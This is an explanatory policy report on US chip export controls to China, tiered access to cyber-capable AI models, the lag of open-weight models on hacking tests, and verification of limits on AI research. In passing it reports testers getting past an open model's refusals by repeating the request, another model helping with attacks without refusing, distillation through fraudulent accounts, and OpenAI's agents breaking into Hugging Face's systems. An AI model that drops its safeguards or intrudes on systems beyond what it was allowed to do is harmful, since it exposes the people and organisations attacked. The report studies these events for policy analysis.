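ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates what China bought legally over these years. It measures each chip in "H100-equivalents", which are the chip's peak calculating speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

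| Chip | Legal for China until | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The flaw in the first rule let Chinese firms buy the H800. They bought 116,000 in a single year, and ChinaTalk counts each as equal to an H100. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, trained R1's predecessor on about 2,000 H800s. ChinaTalk's conversion to H100s understates the H20, however, when the chip is used to run trained models. That work depends heavily on memory speed, and ChinaTalk thinks the H20 is arguably better at it than the H100.

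The Biden administration added three more rules in its last two months. In December 2024, the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory and extended American authority over foreign-made equipment. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. The Canadian firm TechInsights had recently found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei.

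The third was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. Close allies could have bought them almost freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and China would have remained shut out. The rule also covered the trained parameters of some closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's abstract. Companies and several friendly governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before firms had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government's chief auditor in November 2025 to determine whether the press release announcing the change itself counted as a rule. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after the announcement.

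### The H20 and the H200

US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the United States halted sales of Nvidia's H20. In the summer it agreed to allow them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 for a fee of 25 per cent to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20, previously the best chip that could legally be sold to China.

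The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials would now review such exports case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must certify that its sales will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of what it ships. China and Macau together may receive at most half as many units of a product as buyers in the United States. The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese companies' sites outside China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, said in a Bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

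By May 2026 the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, but none had received any. On 14 July Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him calling it a "very small quantity". At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip and that the department had added no Chinese company to its main blacklist since October.

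### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing power to China.

The Bureau replaced the diffusion rule four months after Kessler told the July hearing that it was not worth replacing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according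 to another outlet cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain. The Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rented chips, but it used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and it had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it the power to regulate such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill was still a proposal.

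Congress has done less than the executive branch. The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Bureau change them without advance notice or public comment, which helps explain how policy could reverse so often. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to serve American buyers first. Congress left it out of the final defence bill, but the H200 rule contains a similar condition.

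### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That figure covers chips located in each country. ChinaTalk also counts chips that Chinese firms use remotely:

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
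|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had produced by then. Without the rented chips, the share is 9 per cent. This is close to Epoch AI's figure, but ChinaTalk takes much of its data from Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not independent. The range for the total seems to come from adding the low ends of the four separate ranges together, and likewise the high ends. This makes it too wide if the errors are unrelated, because all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low or far too high at once.

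A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much computing power Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The article concedes that both figures might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The least certain estimates of chips in China are those for smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single criminal case came to light. Trade statistics also provide some evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

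The controls partly caused this uncertainty. When Chinese companies bought openly, Nvidia's accounts showed roughly how many chips they had. Smuggling and renting chips abroad leave far fewer records, so the United States now knows less about China's computing power.

Chinese firms may also be able to use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because sending data over long distances causes delays, but most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. If the chips are suitable for training, the November rule threatens more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese developers.

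### Chinese chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei, the telecommunications firm that leads China's chip effort, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory, because Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will then have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Memory is the tighter limit at first, but by 2028 the quality of the processors matters nearly as much. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories have to print fine circuits in several passes with older equipment, which is slow and spoils more chips.

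Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses company disclosures and satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Some of the chips that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese-made are not wholly Chinese, since Huawei has used processors that TSMC fabricated. Their real performance is also in doubt. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. However, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek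 Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors.

### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026, several Chinese AI leaders played down their chances of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Justin Lin of Alibaba said that month that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. A Huawei executive, however, claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

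All of them have an interest in what they say. Huawei sells the substitute, and a developer that is behind has reason to blame its chips rather than its researchers. The developers' complaints are still the better evidence, because they fit the estimates of supply and because DeepSeek has repeated the point in its technical work. In its report on a model released in December 2025, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to having less computing power for training.

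### China's response

China's commerce ministry says that the United States stretches the idea of national security and abuses export controls to hold back a competitor. In December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* summarises the Bureau's May 2025 warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. The ministry replied that anyone who helped to enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law.

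China has also used its own chokepoints. It refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths, which go into chips, magnets and weapons. It began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington announced its controls on memory chips. In September 2025 the Bureau extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it. China answered in October with broad new controls on rare earths, and within weeks each side had agreed to suspend its measure for a year. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) put the Bureau's side of the agreement into effect. The exchange made it harder to believe American officials' long-standing claim that such controls were security measures and not up for negotiation.

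Beijing has supported domestic chipmakers and discouraged Chinese firms from buying foreign chips. In the summer of 2025, regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security holes in the H20, which the company denied, and urged firms to avoid the chip. When the H200 rule appeared, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

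### Buying time or losing leverage

One reading of this record is that the controls delay China's AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot catch up and that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. ChinaTalk estimates that this many chips would more than double China's total computing power. If this reading is right, China's share of the world's computing power should stay small, its developers should complain of shortages, and its firms should get American chips whenever they can.

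The other reading is that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency and use up American leverage, as Emery-Xu and colleagues warned they might. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) describes two opposing positions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with the companies that would buy them. If this reading is right, Chinese orders will move to domestic suppliers, Chinese software will stop depending on Nvidia's, and China will eventually turn down American chips even when it is allowed to buy them.

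Much of what the first reading predicts has happened. China's share is small, the developers complain, and the smuggling shows that demand for American chips is strong. But some of the second reading's predictions are also coming true. Chinese-made chips now provide about as much computing power inside the country as legal and smuggled imports combined, and Beijing showed little enthusiasm for the H200. Both readings can be right, since a control can cause a shortage now and a rival industry later. CoCom, the Cold War embargo, had a similar effect on Soviet computing, although the Soviet substitutes never became competitive.

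When the United States relaxed its controls to allow H200 sales, it came close to testing whether China would buy the chips, but the result is hard to interpret. American conditions and slow licensing limited sales, yet several firms with approval had received nothing by May, so licences were not the only obstacle. Chinese companies had placed orders while their government hesitated. A company short of computing power wants the best chip this year, but a government that expects American policy to change again has reason to make its companies buy from Huawei. On this account, the reversals of American policy push China toward self-sufficiency as much as the restrictions do.

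Nobody can observe how much computing power China would have without the controls. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and other affected destinations had accounted for about 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese firms would otherwise have obtained a fifth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they would have 4 million from foreign suppliers. By ChinaTalk's count they have about 1.9 million, including smuggled and rented chips, so on that assumption the controls have roughly halved their foreign supply. If they would have obtained only a tenth, or 2 million, the controls have barely reduced it.

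The controls' effect on Chinese industry is just as hard to isolate. China set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a national goal in 2015, years before the first AI chip rule. Its chip industry would have grown without the controls, helped by rising demand from AI companies, though many of those companies would have kept buying from Nvidia.

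## Restricted access to AI models and research results: the record so far

Chip controls do not stop people from copying a model that has already been trained. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, can fit on a portable drive, since a trillion of them stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte. Developers and governments have therefore also tried to control models and the knowledge of how to make them.

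### Degrees of access

A developer can choose how much of a model to hand over, and it loses some control with each step.

| What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change or delete the model | The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, February to November 2019 |
| Use over the internet, for vetted customers | Watch what they do and cut them off | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026 |
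| Use over the internet, for anyone, with dangerous requests refused | Watch, ban users and tighten the refusals | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026 |
| The weights, for vetted researchers | Enforce a contract, if it can find out who broke it | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 |
| The weights, for anyone | Nothing | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, 2026 |

OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Six months later, two computer-science graduates published their own replica. OpenAI released its own model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Meta sent LLaMA's weights only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Vetting works better when users can access a model without receiving its weights.

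### How models and methods spread

Other developers can rediscover a method that is kept secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not disclose how it was trained. About four months later DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and described its training method. Rediscovery often takes little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models came from work on fewer than eight H100 chips. But some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at large scale, so a small laboratory may try one and wrongly discard it.

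Publication spreads methods faster, and leading American developers now publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. Scher's measures for a possible international halt include a stricter control, under which inspectors would review sensitive research before publication. A government could in principle go further and make results secret by law, as Congress did for nuclear data in 1946.

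People also take methods with them when they change jobs. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

A developer can also train its model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation. It needs only a customer's access to put a large number of questions to the stronger model and collect the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three and so is not neutral, but only Anthropic can see the accounts.

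The last route is theft of the weights, which would save the thief the whole cost of training. A 2024 RAND study listed 38 ways to attack them, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. Because the files are large, one defence is to limit how fast data can leave the developer's servers. A thief could copy a terabyte in 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but at a hundredth of that speed it would take nearly four months, during which someone may notice. This defence weakens as developers learn to make smaller models that perform as well.

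### Export law for weights and hacking tools

The United States has adopted export controls on model weights but never put them into effect. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It exempted published weights, since American export law mostly does not cover publicly available information. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them online. The government abandoned the rule before it took effect.

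The threshold would also have been a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5. The rule would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scores at least as high on Epoch AI's index of general capability. So does Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained with less than an eightieth of the computing used for Grok 4.

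An older attempt to control hacking tools ran into a different problem. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement's members added an entry on "intrusion software" to their control lists, to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The term means programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. The entry covered the systems used to create, deliver and control these programs, and the technology for developing them. It didn't cover the programs themselves, because then a victim who took an infected laptop abroad would have broken the law.

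Security researchers objected that they use the controlled tools themselves. They often prove that a flaw is real by writing a program that exploits it and sending the program to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Testing firms break into their clients' networks with tools much like those criminals use. When the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the entry in 2015, Google said that it might need tens of thousands of licences. Attackers would not have applied for licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal risk.

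The department dropped its proposal, and in 2017 the members exempted the disclosure of flaws and the response to attacks. The United States did not adopt its own version until 2022. The entry did give governments some control over spyware firms. Italy, for instance, granted the company Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and revoked it the next year. Still, the researchers were right about the first draft, because a rule that describes a technique applies to everyone who uses it, and defenders use nearly all of the attackers' techniques. A rule that covers AI models good at finding flaws would have the same problem.

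### The network-attack tests of 2026

The best-documented case of developers restricting a model because of what it can do concerns offensive cyber capability, the ability to find flaws in computer systems and break in through them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this capability partly with simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called The Last Ones, a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts.

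In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. By May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also succeeded in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models are equally capable, because a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 10 to 60 per cent could plausibly succeed three times. The network was also an easy target, with no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

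AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has good security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure it, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

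AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test, and again nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A National Cyber Security Centre official, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

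### Who got access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 under Project Glasswing. It gave the model only to what it called "a limited group of critical industry partners" (quoted in Ars Technica's *Mozilla*, 2026). The purpose was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar, which Anthropic said they soon would.

Thirteen large American firms, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, got access to Claude Mythos Preview, while Chinese firms could not get it. The count of thirteen comes from a summary of a research paper in a Romanian news article, Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also had early access and found 271 security flaws to fix in a single release. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos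 Preview* (2026) credits both the better models and its improved methods for directing them and filtering out their false leads.

The paper that Mediafax cites tried to measure the effect of early access. It found that the 13 firms disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected from a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. The increase was about 40 per cent when the comparison group was 26 large firms from outside China. The smaller figure is the better estimate because those 26 firms resemble the 13 more closely. However, Anthropic chose the 13 and may have picked firms that were about to do more security work anyway. A count of disclosed flaws also doesn't show how serious they were or whether users installed the fixes.

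In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model for selected customers. It named Mozilla, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and a firm called Calif among the first users.

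Private companies decide who gets access to these models, much as an export-licensing office does for chips. They determine who counts as a defender, and a customer they turn down has no obvious way to appeal.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A restriction achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable model. Analysts measure the lag between open-weight and closed models, in months, by finding how long ago closed models were at a given open-weight model's level. The lag isn't a forecast of when open models will match the best closed ones, which keep improving.

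Epoch AI's general estimate uses its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best available open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months, compared with three months for 2023 to October 2025.

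This rule favours the open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, but the margins of error overlap, so Epoch AI's rule can give a shorter lag. If the open model had to have the higher score, the average lag would rise to six months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models, so the true lag may be longer.

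AISI tested each model's cyber skills on 70 short tasks of varying difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older, and on one of them, The Last Ones, it tended to stall around step 11. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks.

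| Open model | What the test measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |

AISI had found a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. The most recent figure doesn't continue that trend. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Barry used different tests from AISI's, so the two results can't show that the gap has widened again.

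Two other tests seem to contradict these lags. Mediafax reports that the testing company Vals found that an open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of its hacking objectives, against 81 per cent for a restricted OpenAI model. The security firm A Security found that two open Chinese models matched or beat five closed ones at finding flaws in websites (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). But an assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing body, put Moonshot's newest model significantly below the latest closed ones (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

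Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the tests were. In Vals's harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. The government testers asked Kimi K3 to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, and The Decoder reports that it failed at the most difficult levels. A Security tested models on flaws it had planted itself, and its list of closed models left out the restricted ones. Open models are close behind closed ones on ordinary hacking but further behind on the most difficult kind, which a state would most want to keep to itself.

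The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. This is plausible because distillation can copy only the skills that appear in the stronger model's outputs, and the strongest closed models refuse to write attacks for ordinary customers. If so, vetted access keeps out hackers and also withholds the examples a rival could use to train the same skill. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and a shortage of computing power could also account for the weakness.

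### How long Mythos Preview's ability stayed scarce

The capability was scarce, in the sense that no other developer had it, for a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and by May the model had passed the same 32-step test. OpenAI must have been training it well before the announcement, so nothing Anthropic did with its own model could have prevented this. Mythos Preview remained better at writing attacks, scoring 57 to GPT-5.5's 41 on the benchmark that the government testers later used for Kimi K3.

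People who want to run such a model without anyone watching had to wait longer. In the autumn, Lambert (2026) argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights had then been public for a little over a month, so they were released around the start of September, nearly five months after Mythos Preview.

Barry's estimate suggests that five months is too short. If GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind when its weights came out, it matched the closed models of February or March, before Mythos Preview existed. The difference matters because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, which Epoch AI puts about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. Five months is therefore best read as the minimum time that the restriction and the difficulty of building such a model together kept the full ability out of general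 circulation. How much of that delay was due to the restriction is unknown. There would have been no delay if Anthropic had published the weights in April, but the delay might have been about the same if it had sold the model to everyone with refusals built in.

The lag also measures only what the public can download. Z.ai could use GLM-5.3 before anyone else, and presumably the Chinese government could too if it asked. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the measured lag would grow without any change in what China can do. A government should therefore watch the open-weight lag if it is worried about criminals, but to assess a rival state it needs to know what that state's laboratories have not released.

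### The dispute over open release

Opponents of publishing the weights of such models point out that a release cannot be undone. A company that serves a model from its own computers can ban a user or add a safeguard after an attack, but anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and keep their copy. Existing safeguards on open models are also weak. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by repeating the request, and Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

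Supporters reply that defenders need these models too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can help stop millions more. Price matters for small organisations, and in Vals's tests one attempt cost 2 to 3 dollars with DeepSeek and 17 to 46 dollars with the OpenAI model. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week as gangs can.

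Open weights also let researchers study how a model works inside, as AISI does in some of its safety research, and let users rely on a model that its maker cannot alter or withdraw. Open release spreads power, whereas under Project Glasswing one American company chose which firms would learn about their flaws first. Only one of the 13 firms was a bank, while banks elsewhere had to wait.

The lag data weaken the broadest claims for and against restriction. A restriction that lasts five months won't keep a capability from criminals permanently. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded in June that the argument over limiting Mythos Preview no longer mattered. But a short lag also limits the harm that restriction does to everyone else, since outsiders get any given ability within months, although they never have the newest one as long as the leaders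 keep advancing.

A five-month lead over open models can still be useful. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw, the software's maker releases a fix after one month, and open models can find the flaw after five. A user who installs the fix within a month of its release is protected at least three months before open models can find the flaw, but a hospital that takes a year to install it is exposed for eight months.

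However, a fix can reveal the flaw it corrects. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can see a fix before most users receive it and use it to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website. But if an open model can do this, the hospital in the example is open to attack for the whole year, starting when the fix becomes public. Giving defenders a powerful model early produces more fixes, which protects people who update quickly but may harm those who don't.

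Events in the rest of 2026 support neither a forecast of disaster nor much complacency. Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. After a wave of serious flaws became public in late October, he largely stood by this but said that he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly change in how everyone maintains software. He thinks companies that run large online services have suffered most of the damage so far. Nobody has shown how many of the attacks used open models, which is the figure most needed to resolve the dispute.

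American policy mostly affects developers who already restrict their models. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly leaves out open ones. Z.ai compromised with GLM-5.3 by withholding the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, then releasing them to everyone, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By comparison, Mozilla normally keeps the details of a single bug private for several months after fixing it, because some users are slow to update.

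## Verification of limits on AI research, and what states have accepted

Unlike chip controls and vetted access to models, a limit that binds both sides needs a rival's consent. A state has little reason to accept such a limit unless it can check that the other side keeps to it. If checking is slow, states are tempted to cheat, as in the repeated games described earlier, and the cheating may be discovered too late for anyone to respond.

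### The timing requirement

Verification protects a state only if others can stop a violation before it succeeds:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < breakout time

Suppose inspectors need 4 weeks to discover a violation, governments need 2 weeks to agree on a response, and the response takes 3 weeks to work, for a total of 9 weeks. If the violator needs 26 weeks to reach the forbidden capability, the response takes effect with 17 weeks to spare. If the violator needs only 8 weeks, the response takes effect a week too late, even though the inspectors did their job equally well.

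An average of 4 weeks also does not show how often inspectors would find the violation too late. Inspectors with a 25 per cent chance of finding it in any given week take 4 weeks on average. Deciding and stopping take another 5 weeks, so inspectors must find the violation within 20 weeks in the first case and within 2 weeks in the second. Their chance of failing to do so is about 0.3 per cent in the first case and 56 per cent in the second.

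Governments can decide faster if they agree in advance which evidence will lead to which response. How long it takes to stop a violation depends more on who the violator is. A government can cut off a company's electricity in a day. If the violator is a great power, the others may only be able to restart their own programmes, and what matters then is how long they take to catch up.

Research matters here because it can shorten the breakout time. If a secret discovery cut the computing needed for a 26-week training run by three quarters, the same chips could finish in six and a half weeks, before the 9-week response was complete. Open progress has the same effect more slowly. If better algorithms halved the breakout time every year, it would fall from 26 weeks to 9 in about 18 months. A limit on chips therefore needs either regular tightening or some limit on research.

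### What inspectors would look for

Scher examines how governments could verify a limit on research. He builds on a draft treaty that he co-wrote, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would restrict both chips and research. The research limits would mainly cover work that makes the most advanced general-purpose AI more capable. They might also cover the design of better AI chips, and methods that would defeat inspection, such as ways to train one model across many scattered sites. Some research would be illegal, and some would stay legal under monitoring. Companies such as OpenAI could keep serving their existing models.

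Scher deliberately does not specify which research would be banned. That is reasonable in a paper about methods, but a treaty would have to do so. This could be difficult, because a technique that lets a medical model learn from fewer scans might also improve a general-purpose model, and its inventor may not know this in advance.

He lists 28 mechanisms, five of which he does not count as verification in the usual sense, such as teaching researchers the rules. The main ones give quite different kinds of evidence:

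| Method | What inspectors could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | That a secret project exists, and who runs it | Someone inside has to be willing to talk |
| Intelligence gathering | Signs such as chip rentals, hiring and intercepted messages | A small project leaves few signs |
| Interviews and searches | Whether a suspect has done banned work, often from notes and files | Inspectors need a suspect first |
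| Automated review of code | Whether a declared laboratory is using or testing a new training method | Inspectors must know that they have all the code, and that nobody has fooled the reviewing AI |
| Review of large training runs | Whether a run uses a method that was not previously known | It covers only monitored chips |
| Monitoring of requests to AI models | Whether someone is using AI to do banned research | Users can disguise requests or run a model elsewhere |
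| Tests of finished models | Whether a model is better than the permitted inputs can explain | The result justifies an investigation but proves nothing |
| Signed statements by several employees | That these employees deny any violation | A competent conspiracy will sign too |

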